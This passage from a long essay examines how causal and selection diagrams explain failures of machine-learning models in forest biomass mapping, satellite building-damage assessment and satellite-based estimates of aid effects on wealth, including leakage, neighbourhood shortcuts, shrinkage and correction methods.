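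This method estimated the error reliably in every situation except when the model was applied to a separate region. There, both it and spatial cross-validation underestimated the error because the region contained conditions unlike any in training. Spatial cross-validation can therefore overestimate or underestimate error. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy only for places whose predictors resemble the training data. This restriction would not exclude a region where imagery resembling the training data corresponds to a different biomass, a difference that a selection node would mark.

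Ploton and colleagues had already taken a step towards matching the test to the map. They used the results of their varying-radius test to map the expected R² for each square, given its distance from the nearest field data. This map showed users where to trust the predictions, which a single overall score can't do.

A probability sample of a rainforest is expensive but possible. In *Spatial Distribution of Carbon Stored in Forests*, Xu, Saatchi and colleagues (2017) chose 216 locations at random within a grid of the Democratic Republic of Congo's forests. They surveyed about 2,000 hectares at each by airborne LiDAR, which measures canopy height with a laser. They estimated about 300 tonnes of biomass per hectare in humid forest, compared with about 430 in networks of African research plots. They attribute the gap mainly to the different regions studied and to the sampling, since research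 plots tend to be in old, undisturbed forest. A weakness of the laser survey is that the researchers converted height to biomass using 92 field plots, which they couldn't place entirely at random.

### Neighbouring plots are not independent draws

In the invented forest, researchers chose the districts at random, so the diagram has no arrow from biomass to R and there is no selection bias. The diagram also needs no selection node, because the same process produces biomass in every district. Yet R² is 0.80 in one test and 0 in another. This difference is caused by *leakage*, in which information about the test plots reaches the model through training plots that share their unrecorded conditions.

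Selection theory and transport theory, in their standard forms, have no place for leakage. Their diagrams describe the variables of a single unit and treat every other unit as an independent draw from the same distribution. The theorems then establish what could be computed from unlimited data of that kind. Leakage arises because a thousand plots in one district provide a thousand measurements but only one example of a district average. Showing it in a diagram requires two plots at once:

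biomass of training plot ← local conditions → biomass of test plot

One remedy is to treat each district as a single unit. The districts are independent draws, so spatial cross-validation by district is ordinary random cross-validation on those units. Medical researchers do the same when they keep all of a patient's X-rays on one side of the train-test split, as Zech and colleagues did by testing on new patients. But the correlation between real forest plots fades gradually, without the clear boundaries that separate patients, so any choice of cluster size is a judgement. Ploton and colleagues concluded that even their 150 km clusters had left some test squares too close to the training data.

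Some theorists have dropped the assumption that units are independent. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects from Dependent Data* (Sherman, 2019) gives a complete algorithm for deciding when researchers can compute causal effects even though units influence one another and some common causes are unrecorded. Rabel and Runge observe that transport theory adds selection nodes so that data from different populations can again count as independent draws from one larger model. Their theory instead starts from mechanisms that repeat across time, place or experiment. This lets it combine dependent data from different settings, but it leaves out selection bias. Both works are about computing causal quantities, so neither provides a ready-made way to score a biomass map.

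### Recent African maps

Recent mapmakers take the proximity of training and test data more seriously, though not always at every stage. In *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest*, Rodríguez-Veiga, Carreiras and colleagues (2025) mapped biomass across Africa for years between 2007 and 2017. They predicted canopy height, dividing the training data into ten regions for cross-validation to avoid overoptimistic scores. They then converted height to biomass with a formula fitted to half the squares in six airborne LiDAR datasets, and checked the finished map against the other half. The check gave an R² of 0.85, which they warn "may be overoptimistic, due to the spatial proximity to the training data".

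The map's R² was 0.70 against separate field plots, averaged into 463 larger squares across the continent. Even this is weak evidence of accuracy within rainforest, because the map also covers savanna, where biomass averages only about 32 tonnes per hectare. A model can therefore achieve a high R² largely by telling savanna from rainforest, much as the pneumonia network raised its pooled AUC by telling hospitals apart. Recognising savanna is useful in a continental map, but it doesn't help decide which of two rainforests holds more carbon. The typical error against the field plots was 33%, higher than the 28% that Ploton and colleagues got in dense forest by predicting the average everywhere. The two percentages come from different data, but they show that comparing R² values of 0.70 and 0.14 directly would be misleading.

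Sagang and colleagues mapped forest biomass in the Congo Basin for 2020 at 100-metre resolution. They trained a separate model for each main forest type, so the relation between the predictors and biomass could differ between types. They tested most of the models on ten spatial clusters and report an average R² of 0.6. Their predictors included canopy heights based on laser measurements from space, which are probably much more informative than MODIS reflectance. However, their reference values also came from laser measurements, made from aircraft, and not directly from measured trees, so a shared error in converting height to biomass could go unnoticed.

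They checked the canopy heights on a random 20% of the measured squares. Random selection is easier to defend at that stage, because the models worked within tiles 20 km wide and mainly filled gaps between nearby measurements.

Most of the airborne data came from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Xu and colleagues placed their main flights at random. Withholding all the data from a random sample of those flights would give an almost direct estimate of the map's accuracy in that country, at least against laser-based biomass.

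## Building damage judged by the neighbourhood

After a disaster, neighbouring buildings tend to have similar damage, because the same flood, fire or wind reached them all. The biomass models benefited from this kind of similarity through training plots that lay near the test plots. A model that assesses building damage from satellite images can use the similarity more directly, because its input image also shows the building's neighbours. Spatial cross-validation would not prevent this.

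In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much nine damage-assessment models rely on a building's surroundings. The models ranged from networks that label every pixel to one that passes information between nearby buildings. All nine were trained on xBD, a public dataset of satellite images taken before and after 19 disasters. In *xBD*, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) describe how annotators outlined about 850,000 buildings and labelled each one "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage" or "destroyed".

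The nine models had similar overall scores, with macro-F1 between 0.786 and 0.822. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones.

### Buildings that disagree with their neighbours

Guo and colleagues sorted the 53,850 test buildings by how well each matched its neighbours, the other buildings within 64 pixels (about 30 metres).

| Group | Definition | Buildings |
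|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, but fewer than 25% of neighbours are | 704 |
| Isolated intact | Intact, but at least 75% of neighbours are damaged | 544 |
| Level-discordant | Damaged, as are at least 25% of neighbours, but fewer than 25% share its level | 694 |
| Mixed | None of the above | 2,216 |
| No neighbours | No other building within 64 pixels | 6,636 |

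The *discordant* buildings are the isolated and level-discordant buildings combined. They make up 3.6% of the test set, so a model could get all of them wrong and still classify 96% of buildings correctly.

The models assigned the correct damage level to between 94% and 96% of concordant buildings. But they detected only 50% to 68% of isolated damaged buildings and recognised only 57% to 78% of isolated intact buildings as intact. Models that did better on one group tended to do worse on the other. The average of the two rates, which Guo and colleagues call discordant balanced accuracy, was between 0.61 and 0.67 for every model. A model that called every building damaged would score 0.5. The model with the highest macro-F1 ranked fifth on this measure, and the model with the lowest macro-F1 ranked first.

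Isolated damage may be harder to see, as small pneumothoraces are, so these results do not prove reliance on the neighbourhood. Labelling errors could also contribute. A mislabelled building on an otherwise uniform street looks discordant, and a model that judges it correctly is marked wrong. Experts found and corrected errors in 2% to 3% of the xBD labels they sampled. If the number of buildings still mislabelled were just 0.5% of the size of the concordant group, it would be about 215, compared with 1,942 discordant buildings in total.

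### Moving a building to another street

To separate the building from its surroundings, Guo and colleagues moved buildings between images:

1. They chose 500 damaged and 500 intact buildings from the concordant group.
2. They cut each building out of its before and after images, along with a rim 4 pixels wide.
3. For each damaged building, they found an empty site in another test image where all the labelled buildings within 64 pixels were intact. For each intact building, they found a site where all of those buildings had major damage or were destroyed. Every site had at least four such neighbours.
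4. They pasted the building into both images without changing its pixels or covering any other building.
5. They counted a building as "called damaged" if the model gave it more than a 50% chance of any damage.

For disasters other than floods, the models still classified only 11% to 23% of the damaged buildings as damaged after the move, but 73% to 87% of the intact ones. When the researchers painted over the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models classified 56% to 89% of the empty sites as damaged.

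These ranges cover seven of the nine models. Guo and colleagues give no relocation results for the other two, which also receive the building's outline as input, although they state in their conclusion that those models' predictions follow the surroundings too.

### Are pasted images a fair test?

Pasting can change a network's output for reasons unrelated to damage. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted objects into photographs and found that object detectors often missed or misnamed them. Pasting an object also sometimes changed the detections of other objects it did not touch. Rosenfeld and colleagues list possible causes, including the abrupt edges around a pasted object, which are unlike anything in the training images.

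An edge that made the building hard to interpret could explain why models labelled intact buildings as damaged and damaged buildings as intact, because the models would then have to rely on the surroundings. An edge that merely looked like damage could explain only the first error.

Guo and colleagues also tested a model given only the building and a 4-pixel rim, with everything else blacked out. After the move, it still classified 90% to 91% of the damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4% to 5% of the intact ones. The pasted pixels therefore contained enough evidence to judge most of these buildings. But this result can't rule out an effect of the pasted edges. The researchers had pasted each building with a rim of the same width, so the building-only model's input was almost the same before and after the move and included hardly any of the edge.

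A better control would move a damaged building to a different damaged street. If the models still called it damaged, the pasting itself could not be the problem. Guo and colleagues report no such control. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a similar one. It used an image editor to remove objects from photographs, then ran other copies through the same editor with instructions to preserve the content. Removing an object changed the models' answers more than the editing alone did.

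An older test has different weaknesses. In *xFBD*, Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) took images of Palu, Indonesia, from before the 2018 tsunami and blended one damaged building from the later image into each. Each building stayed in its original location, and the blending avoided a sharp edge, though it can alter the building's colours. The seven models detected only 1% to 6% of these buildings. The two tests are unlikely to share an artefact, so together they are good evidence that the models rely on the surroundings.

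The relocation test probably exaggerates how often this reliance causes errors in practice. The models missed 77% to 89% of the relocated damaged buildings, which had no damaged neighbours, but only 32% to 50% of the real isolated ones, which can have a few.

Models also miss isolated damage for reasons other than the surroundings. The building-only model detected 57% of isolated damaged buildings, about the same as an otherwise similar model whose input included the surroundings (58%). It missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, at least six times its miss rate for concordant ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is rare in training and may look different, for example because there is less debris. Label errors could also be part of the explanation.

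Hiding the surroundings did help with isolated intact buildings. The building-only model recognised 84% of them, against 75% for the model with the wider view. On real buildings, relying on the neighbourhood therefore seems to cause false alarms more than missed damage.

### Why floods are different

xBD defines flood damage partly by a building's surroundings. Its damage scale lists "water surrounding structure" under minor damage and "surrounded by water/mud" under major damage, and a building partly or completely covered by water or mud counts as destroyed. Moving a house from a flooded street to a dry one can therefore change its correct label even if none of its own pixels change, so a model's changed prediction may be correct.

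The diagram for floods needs a direct arrow from the surrounding water to the label. This path holds wherever people use the same damage scale, so it does not make the water a shortcut feature. Hiding the surroundings lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 on floods but by only 0.01 on other disasters.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction for text. The director's name should not affect whether a model classifies a film review as positive, but the word "not" should, although it doesn't determine the label by itself. They measure this by the *probability of necessity*, the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were different. Changing a feature and checking that the prediction stays the same is a fair test only if this probability is low.

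For floods, a better test would check whether the model uses water correctly. Gupta and colleagues did not count rivers, lakes and ponds as flood water, so moving an intact house beside a lake should not change its label, but surrounding it with flood water should.

Using water to grade damage is also normal official practice. The *PDA Pocket Guide* (2025), a manual for damage inspectors from the American emergency-management agency FEMA, grades flooded homes largely by how high the water rose inside. For other disasters, it grades the condition of the roof, walls and foundation. Satellite images can't show a waterline inside a house, so the water around it is the nearest visible substitute.

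As Bell and Wang argue, the task determines which features are relevant, and here the damage scale defines the task. Guo and colleagues make an exception only for floods, but the scale also lists "volcanic flow nearby" under minor damage, so eruptions should arguably be an exception too.

Annotators may also have used surroundings, less formally, to assign other labels. Gupta and colleagues note that analysts regularly use context to assess damage, and Melamed and colleagues show adjacent buildings that have different labels but no obvious difference between their roofs. If annotators relied on the surroundings when a roof was unclear, a model that does the same is partly reproducing how they made the labels.

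### Reliance without a shift

Outside floods, the main link between a building and its surroundings is a common cause:

damage to the building ← force of the disaster → damage to its neighbours → surroundings in the image

This path is open in both the training and test images of xBD, so a model can rely on it even when there is no distribution shift. Whenever a building's own pixels are not enough to determine its damage, the surroundings add information, as the hospital's mark did on pooled X-rays.

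A rough calculation shows how much the neighbours' condition can matter. The building-only model flagged about 90% of the relocated damaged buildings and 5% of the intact ones, so a flag from it multiplies the odds of damage by about 18. In xBD's test set, roughly 2% of buildings with mostly intact neighbours are damaged, or odds of 1 to 49. Combining the two gives odds of 18 to 49, or a 27% chance of damage, so someone who used both kinds of evidence correctly would still call such a building intact. A plainly collapsed roof would be much stronger evidence than an average flag, so the calculation does not justify every error. But a changed prediction after relocation does not by itself prove that the model used the evidence badly.

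The value of context also varies between disasters. Hasan and Yeum (2026), in *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, measured clustering in xBD with *Moran's I*, which is near 0 when neighbours are no more alike than by chance and positive when they are more alike. In the training images, it averaged 0.49 for tsunamis but 0.17 for the dataset's only earthquake, in Mexico City. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) describes that earthquake's damage as scattered among small individual buildings.

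Hasan and Yeum built one of the nine models that Guo and colleagues tested. Their model learns how far away neighbours can be and still be useful for each type of disaster, so it gives distant neighbours more weight where damage clusters over a wider area. They warn that forcing predictions for neighbouring buildings to agree can cause bias where clustering is weak.

### Where damage is more scattered

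A model that judges a building's damage by its neighbourhood can fail to transport when damage clusters differently in the target domain. In an earthquake, for instance, a weak building can collapse beside a strong one that stays standing. A selection node then points to whatever determines how damage varies within a street, such as the mix of construction types.

Guo and colleagues give the example of İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the February 2023 earthquakes. There, 43% of damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 10% in xBD's non-flood disasters. A model that judges buildings by their surroundings is therefore likely to miss a much larger share of the damage in İslahiye.

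However, these percentages exaggerate the change in what intact neighbours imply about a building. Only 7% of İslahiye's labelled buildings were damaged, and where damage is rare, a damaged building is more likely to have intact neighbours. Prediction depends on the chance that a building with mostly intact neighbours is damaged, which was at least 3% in İslahiye (75 of at most 2,395 buildings) and roughly 2% in xBD. The model's probabilities for such buildings might therefore be somewhat too low in İslahiye, but even a model with perfect probabilities would tend to miss scattered damage if it flagged only buildings that were more likely damaged than not.

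Selection may also have made damage look more clustered in xBD than it was. Only a small part of the available imagery showed damage, so Gupta and colleagues chose areas that did, plus a small buffer of surrounding land. An area with one damaged building would have been easier to overlook than a destroyed district. This adds an arrow from the amount of damage in an area to R, but the size of the effect is unknown.

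In İslahiye, one model detected 1% of the destroyed buildings, and two others detected about 31%. The scattered damage may be one reason, but the buildings and images also differed from those in the training data. On the outskirts, one model classified 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged. Guo and colleagues attribute such false alarms to snow, which changed how the surroundings looked between the two images.

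Results from other disasters suggest that differences in the buildings' own appearance matter more. Hasan and Yeum tested a model that saw each building with only a small margin around it. Its macro-F1 was 0.82 on new images from disasters it had trained on, but 0.43 on disasters left out of training. Reliance on distant neighbours can't explain that drop. Adding information from neighbours raised the score on the left-out disasters to 0.45 with an ordinary network and 0.50 with Hasan and Yeum's own network, so context helped on average.

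One remedy is to use data from the target. *HASTE* (2026) describes a system that trains a new model for each disaster scene, using areas an analyst has marked as damaged or intact. The model can learn how damage looks and clusters in that scene, provided the analyst marks some of the scattered damage too.

### A remedy and its control

Guo and colleagues instead add two smaller models to an existing one without retraining it. One is the building-only model. The other's input includes the surroundings, but during training the researchers swapped these half the time for the surroundings of another building from the same disaster, leaving the label unchanged. They also trained it on discordant buildings five times as often. For each damage level, they multiply the three models' probabilities and choose the level with the highest product. For floods, they use the existing model alone.

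Suppose each building is classified as either damaged or intact. If the existing model gives a 20% chance of damage and the other two give 90% and 60%, the odds multiply to 27 to 8, so the combined prediction is "damaged". The resulting 77% counts shared evidence more than once, as in the hip-fracture simulation, so it is not a reliable probability.

This addition raised the macro-F1 of all nine models by 0.003 to 0.021 and their balanced accuracy on discordant buildings by 2.6 to 6.6 percentage points. In the relocation test, the share of intact buildings classified as damaged fell to between 27% and 44%. Some of that improvement was guaranteed, because the building-only model's input barely changes when a building is moved, so the gains on real discordant buildings are better evidence that the addition helps.

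Retraining on Melamed and colleagues' blended images worked less well. The retrained model detected 88% of the blended buildings, but its discordant balanced accuracy on real buildings stayed at 0.67. It detected slightly more isolated damage but raised more false alarms.

Combining several models usually improves accuracy whatever their design. As a control, Guo and colleagues combined three ordinary models that could all see the surroundings:

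| Model or combination | Macro-F1 | Concordant accuracy | Discordant balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0.785 | 0.947 | 0.669 |
| Building-only model | 0.744 | 0.927 | 0.700 |
| Three ordinary models | 0.799 | 0.953 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary model plus the two added models | 0.796 | 0.950 | 0.701 |

The control raised macro-F1 by about as much as the remedy did, but it barely changed balanced accuracy on discordant buildings. The gain in macro-F1 therefore came from combining models, and the gain on discordant buildings came from the design of the two added models.

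The control also shows that models can rely much less on context with almost no drop in their overall score. In that sense they use more context than they need, but not necessarily too much for the buildings in xBD. Compared with the three ordinary models, the remedy got about 55 more discordant buildings right and about 130 more concordant ones wrong. Differences this small could vary between training runs, but they don't suggest that relying less on context reduces the total number of errors.

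Whether the remedy is worth using depends on the task. An agency estimating total damage in a region like those in xBD has little reason to prefer it to the control. A rescue team looking for single collapsed buildings, or an analyst mapping missile strikes, has good reason to accept more errors on streets where the buildings are in similar condition if that means fewer errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours.

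## Satellite poverty maps used to estimate the effects of aid

Some economists use a model's predictions to estimate how much an aid programme raised household wealth. This is a causal question, unlike those in the earlier cases, where people used a model to judge a patient, a forest or a building. If x is the programme and y is wealth, the economists are estimating P(y|do(x)). Errors in the predictions can bias their estimate even if the researchers chose the programme's villages at random.

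Researchers use satellite-based predictions of wealth to estimate the effects of aid because surveys are expensive. *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact of Anti-Poverty Programs* (Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro, 2021) studied a programme in rural Kenya by inferring changes in wealth from changes in housing quality visible from space. Its results were consistent with those of a field survey. A common procedure is to train a model on places with surveys, then compare its average predictions for places with and without a programme. According to *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024), about half of the recent papers with satellite-based outcomes in leading economics journals did this.

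### Predicting wealth from images

In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict night-time brightness from daytime images. They then predicted household survey results in five African countries from the features the network had learned. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained networks directly on survey data from about 20,000 African villages.

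The surveys record which assets a household owns, such as a television, a car or a flush toilet. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) describes a current model that predicts a neighbourhood's average score on an asset index from 0 to 100. Its input is a series of daytime and night-time images covering a square 6.72 km wide. *SustainBench* (2021) explains that public survey data give coordinates up to 10 km from the true location to protect privacy. An image can therefore miss the surveyed village altogether. In *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, Pettersson and Daoud (2025) allowed for this displacement in training and linked nearby locations, which improved accuracy slightly.

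The maps remain fairly accurate overall in new countries. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a network whose predictions correlated with surveyed wealth at 0.87 under familiar conditions and 0.83 in ten countries left out of training. In those ten countries, the predictions averaged 0.115 on an index whose true average was -0.049. Such an offset does not bias the estimated effect of aid if it is the same in places with and without the programme, because it cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

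Accuracy is much lower within towns alone or villages alone. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes Yeh and colleagues' data, calculates the correlation separately for urban and rural places and reports the lower of the two. This lower correlation was 0.60 when the training data included places from the test countries and 0.45 when they did not. Three training methods designed for changing conditions scored between 0.39 and 0.44. Towns are usually richer than villages and easy to recognise from space, so a model can do well overall even if it ranks villages poorly. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) notes that poverty is more common in villages.

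Changes in wealth are also harder to predict than levels. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) used censuses that covered the same places in Malawi and Mozambique about ten years apart. Older models predicted levels well, but their predictions of change were often near random. A new model, Tempov, explained 69% of the variation in change in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique. When trained on only 5% of the earlier census, it explained 31% and 29%.

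### An effect that looks too small

Wealth predictions tend to be too high for poor places and too low for rich ones. If two neighbourhoods look the same from space but score 40 and 60 on the index, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict 50 for both. Predictions therefore vary less than actual wealth, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe shrinkage with a straight line:

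prediction = k × wealth + m + error

If the error is unrelated to the programme, subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's removes the constant m and leaves k times the true effect. If predictions rise by only 0.6 units for each unit of true wealth (k = 0.6), a programme that raises wealth by 0.5 units appears to raise it by 0.3.

Their own networks, trained on surveys from 30 African countries, explained about 75% of the variation in wealth and had an average slope k of 0.79. These figures are close because a model that predicts the average wealth of all places that look alike has a slope equal to the share of variation it explains. By the same rule, a correlation of 0.45 among villages would mean a slope of about 0.2 (0.45 squared), so an effect of 0.5 there would appear as about 0.1.

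Shrinkage cannot create an effect, but Rambachan and colleagues point out that it can reverse the sign of an average. Suppose a programme raises wealth by 6 points in villages, where the slope is 0.2, and lowers it by 3 points in towns, where the slope is 0.8. If half the places are villages, the true average effect is a gain of 1.5 points, but the estimate from the predictions is a loss of 0.6 points.

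### An effect that is not there

Now suppose the programme builds roads that make nobody richer. In the survey data, places with more roads tend to be richer, so the model has learned to predict more wealth where it detects roads. If the new roads raise the average prediction by 0.3, the programme appears to raise wealth by 0.3. The estimate was also 0.3 in the previous example, where the true effect was 0.5.

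Both examples fit one equation:

apparent effect = k × true effect + b

The term b is any change in the predictions that the programme causes beyond what its effect on wealth would normally produce. In the road example, b depends on how much the model relies on roads and how many roads the programme builds. b can also be negative. For example, if households save their gains, a real effect of 0.5 might not show up in the images at all.

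*Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables* (Proctor, Carleton and Sum, 2026) derives a more general version and gives a similar example. In that example, a model has learned that areas with grazing livestock have higher earnings, partly because richer people buy more animals. If a trial then gives animals to randomly chosen people, the model will overestimate those people's earnings.

To see how much such errors matter, they estimated relationships between 40 pairs of variables, such as income and forest cover, across the United States. When they replaced the outcome with a satellite-based prediction, the estimated relationship was off by a median of 10% and a mean of 37%. Fewer than a quarter of the 95% confidence intervals contained the estimate from ground data. Errors that varied with the explanatory variable, as b does, caused most of the bias. Shrinkage and random error alone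 explained very little of the variation in bias between pairs. The experiment compared places and involved no aid programmes, so it is evidence that such errors are common in satellite predictions, but not that aid often produces them.

### Where the arrows go

The model learned how wealth and images vary together across places. They need not change together in the same way when a programme intervenes. The causal diagram of Rambachan and colleagues has two routes from aid to the image:

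- aid → wealth → image
- aid → image

In the road example, the second arrow represents the roads. A poor village with a new road looks like the richer villages in the training data, so aid changes P(image|wealth). Without the arrow, a village in the programme would look like any other village of equal wealth, and P(image|wealth) would be the same with and without aid.

Survey data often do not record who received aid. In that case, we can treat the surveyed places as the source population and the programme's villages as the target, and draw a selection node pointing at the image. We would need the same node if the two sets of images came from different seasons or satellites. If the programme makes people richer, we draw another selection node pointing at wealth.

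A selection node at wealth is enough to shrink the estimated effect. Suppose half of the surveyed villages are poor, and metal roofs are common in 20% of poor villages and 80% of better-off ones. A model trained on these villages predicts an 80% chance that a village is better off if metal roofs are common there, and a 20% chance otherwise. A programme then raises the share of better-off villages from 50% to 70%. Metal roofs are now common in 62% of the programme's villages, up from 50%, so the average prediction rises from 50% to 57%. The apparent effect is 7 percentage points instead of 20.

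This is the same prevalence problem as in the pneumonia models. P(image|wealth) has stayed the same, but P(wealth|image), which the model estimates, has changed. In the programme's villages, the correct chance of being better off is now 90% with metal roofs and 37% without.

Bareinboim and Pearl explicitly excluded measurement bias from their 2016 account of confounding, selection and transport. Their diagrams can show assumptions about measurement, but their formulas treat recorded outcomes as accurate. If a study of the road programme treated predicted wealth as measured wealth, applying a transport formula could extend the false effect of 0.3 to another country.

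### Corrections without new surveys

The simplest correction is to estimate k on surveyed places held back from training, then divide the apparent effect by it. In the shrinkage example, 0.3 divided by 0.6 gives the correct 0.5. In the road example, it also gives 0.5, which is further from the true effect of zero than the uncorrected estimate. Pettersson and colleagues prove that the correction works if the line fits and the errors are unrelated to the programme. In their simulations, which met those conditions, it reduced the average error from 0.48 to 0.05. The slope k must also hold for the places under study. Dividing by a continental slope of 0.79 would barely help among villages where the slope is 0.2.

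They also tested a correction based on *Tweedie's formula*, which adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. It assumes that errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the programme. It did slightly better in the simulations, with an average error of 0.04, but the reason is unclear. In the printed formula, the adjustment averages zero within each group, so only division by k can change the difference between groups, and they set k to 1 in their tests. The calculation they ran may therefore have differed from the printed formula.

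On real data, Pettersson and colleagues compared villages in districts that had World Bank or Chinese aid projects with villages elsewhere. The uncorrected predictions missed the surveyed differences by an average of 0.69 points on the 100-point index, and the Tweedie correction reduced this to 0.57. This is a modest gain, and the test was fairly easy because the model had trained on randomly chosen villages from the same surveys, probably including some near similar projects. The surveyed differences also may not be effects of aid, since donors do not choose districts at random. The researchers themselves warn against treating the corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

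Rambachan and colleagues work from P(image|wealth) instead. With two levels of wealth and one visible feature, their method reduces to a ratio:

effect on wealth = change in the feature due to the programme / difference in the feature between better-off and poor places

In the roof example, the programme raised the share of villages where metal roofs are common by 12 percentage points. That share is 60 points higher among better-off villages than among poor ones. Dividing 12 by 60 gives 0.2, which is the correct effect of 20 points. The surveyed places can be richer or poorer than the programme's villages, provided that equally wealthy places look the same in both.

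If the survey data include no places with the programme, the method also requires that aid affect the image only through wealth. A programme that handed out metal roofs could produce the same 12-point rise, and the ratio would again be 20 points even if nobody became better off. Researchers can allow for this by assuming a limit on the direct effect. If the programme could have changed the share of villages with metal roofs by at most 6 points in either direction without changing wealth, the true effect is between 10 and 30 points.

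They can also repeat the calculation with different features. If the assumptions hold, calculations based on roofs and on night-time lights should give about the same estimate. In the road example, a calculation based on roofs might find no effect while one based on roads finds a large effect.

Rambachan and colleagues tested the method on a programme in India that introduced biometric cards for receiving government payments. Surveyors had measured poverty throughout the study area, so the true outcomes were available for comparison. Of the 291 sub-districts, the method used outcomes from only 136, none of which had the programme early. It also used outcomes from villages outside the study. For three measures of poverty, its estimates had the same sign as those from the full data and were similar in size. A payment card is a favourable case because it isn't visible in satellite images, but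 a check for direct effects was still borderline for one of the three measures.

### Corrections that use surveys of the programme

Surveying some of the programme's villages can reveal a direct effect on the images. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small survey to correct the average of many predictions:

corrected average = average prediction + average of (surveyed wealth - prediction) in the surveyed places

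To estimate an effect, researchers do this separately for places with and without the programme. In the road example, the survey would show that the model overestimates wealth by 0.3 more in the programme's villages than elsewhere, so the corrected effect is zero. In the shrinkage example, the survey would show that the model underestimates the gain by 0.2, so the corrected effect is 0.5. Researchers can make this correction without knowing which problem they have.

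The surveyed places must be a random sample of each group, or at least have the same average prediction error as the group. Rambachan and colleagues show that surveys from another region can bias the estimate towards that region's difference between places with and without aid. In their simulations, when a random sample from the study was available, their method had standard errors up to 40% smaller than those of prediction-powered inference, because their method could also use surveys from elsewhere.

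*Multiple imputation* treats the wealth of unsurveyed places as missing data. Researchers use the surveyed places to model how wealth depends on the prediction and the programme, then use the model to fill in several plausible values for each unsurveyed place. They estimate the effect with each set of values and average the results. In the American data, Proctor and colleagues used this method to reduce the median bias from 10% to 2%, but with fewer than about 500 surveyed places, the median bias was larger than with no correction. The method assumes that P(wealth|prediction, programme) is the same in surveyed and unsurveyed places. This assumption fails if the surveys come from a generally richer region.

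| Correction | Surveys needed | Can it remove a false effect from new roads? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the slope | Any similar places | No |
| Ratio based on P(image\|wealth) | Places without the programme | No, but it can set limits |
| The same method, applied separately with and without aid | Places with and without the programme, possibly elsewhere | Yes |
| Multiple imputation | Places with and without the programme | Yes, if the surveyed places are comparable |
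| Prediction-powered inference | Random samples of both groups in the study | Yes |

Pettersson and colleagues object that national surveys in Africa cost millions of dollars and that cuts to American aid have made new ones unlikely. A study of one programme needs to survey only a sample of its own villages and the comparison villages, but how much surveying the predictions save depends on how good they are in those villages. Vadlamani and colleagues estimated average wealth in the ten new countries using a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which made 200 surveyed places as informative as about 650 without predictions. Adapting the model to the new countries raised this to about 770. Among villages where the correlation is only 0.45, the same formula implies that 200 surveyed places would be as informative as about 250 without predictions.

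## What the six diagnoses show about the frameworks

Researchers attributed the faults of the pneumonia and hip-fracture models to confounding, and those of the COVID-19 and building-damage models to shortcuts, but the diagrams differ within each pair. Hip fractures and chest drains also have different diagrams, so they have separate rows in the table. In the table, "home" means new cases from the source population, and reliance counts as shown only if someone changed a feature and observed the model's output.

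| Case | Researchers' word | Quantity wanted | Selection node (S) or inclusion indicator (R) | Should it be right at home? | Does the conclusion transport? | Reliance shown by intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Confounding | P*(y\|x) at a new hospital | S → disease, probably also S → image and S → label | Yes, apart from labelling errors | Not directly | No |
| COVID-19 | Shortcut | P(y\|x) at the source hospitals and elsewhere | disease → R ← source | No | No | Yes, by swapping text |
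| Hip fracture | Confounding | P(y\|x), or the likelihood ratio for a doctor | None while hospital routine stays the same | Yes | Only where routine is the same | No |
| Chest drains | Hidden stratification | P*(y\|x) for untreated patients | S → drain | Yes, for all X-rayed patients | No | No |
| Forest biomass | Spatial autocorrelation | Biomass of unmeasured forest | Perhaps biomass → R, but this is not the main fault | Only near measured plots | Little sign of it | No |
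| Building damage | Shortcut | Damage to each building | None in xBD; S → pattern of damage in a new disaster | Mostly | Not where damage is more scattered | Yes, by moving buildings |
| Effects of aid | Shrinkage | P(y\|do(x)) | S → wealth, and S → image if aid is visible from space | Yes, for average wealth | Not without correction | No |

### Where the diagnosis changed the remedy

The diagnosis made the most difference for the aid studies. Calling the problem "shrinkage" suggests dividing the apparent effect by the slope, but a direct arrow from aid to the image means researchers need surveys from places that received the aid.

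Calling the pneumonia models' problem "confounding" suggests hiding the hospital's identity. Placing a selection node at the disease suggests correcting for local prevalence instead, although that correction alone would not have been enough. Calling the chest-drain problem "hidden stratification" suggests reporting results for each subgroup, whereas placing a selection node at the drain shows that the data lack X-rays taken before treatment.

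The theory helped less with COVID-19. DeGrave and Janizek recommended collecting data from both infected and uninfected patients at every hospital, and they did not need a recoverability theorem to do so. The theory adds a list of other data that would also be enough. It also predicts that the models fail even at the hospitals that supplied the images, but nobody has tested this properly.

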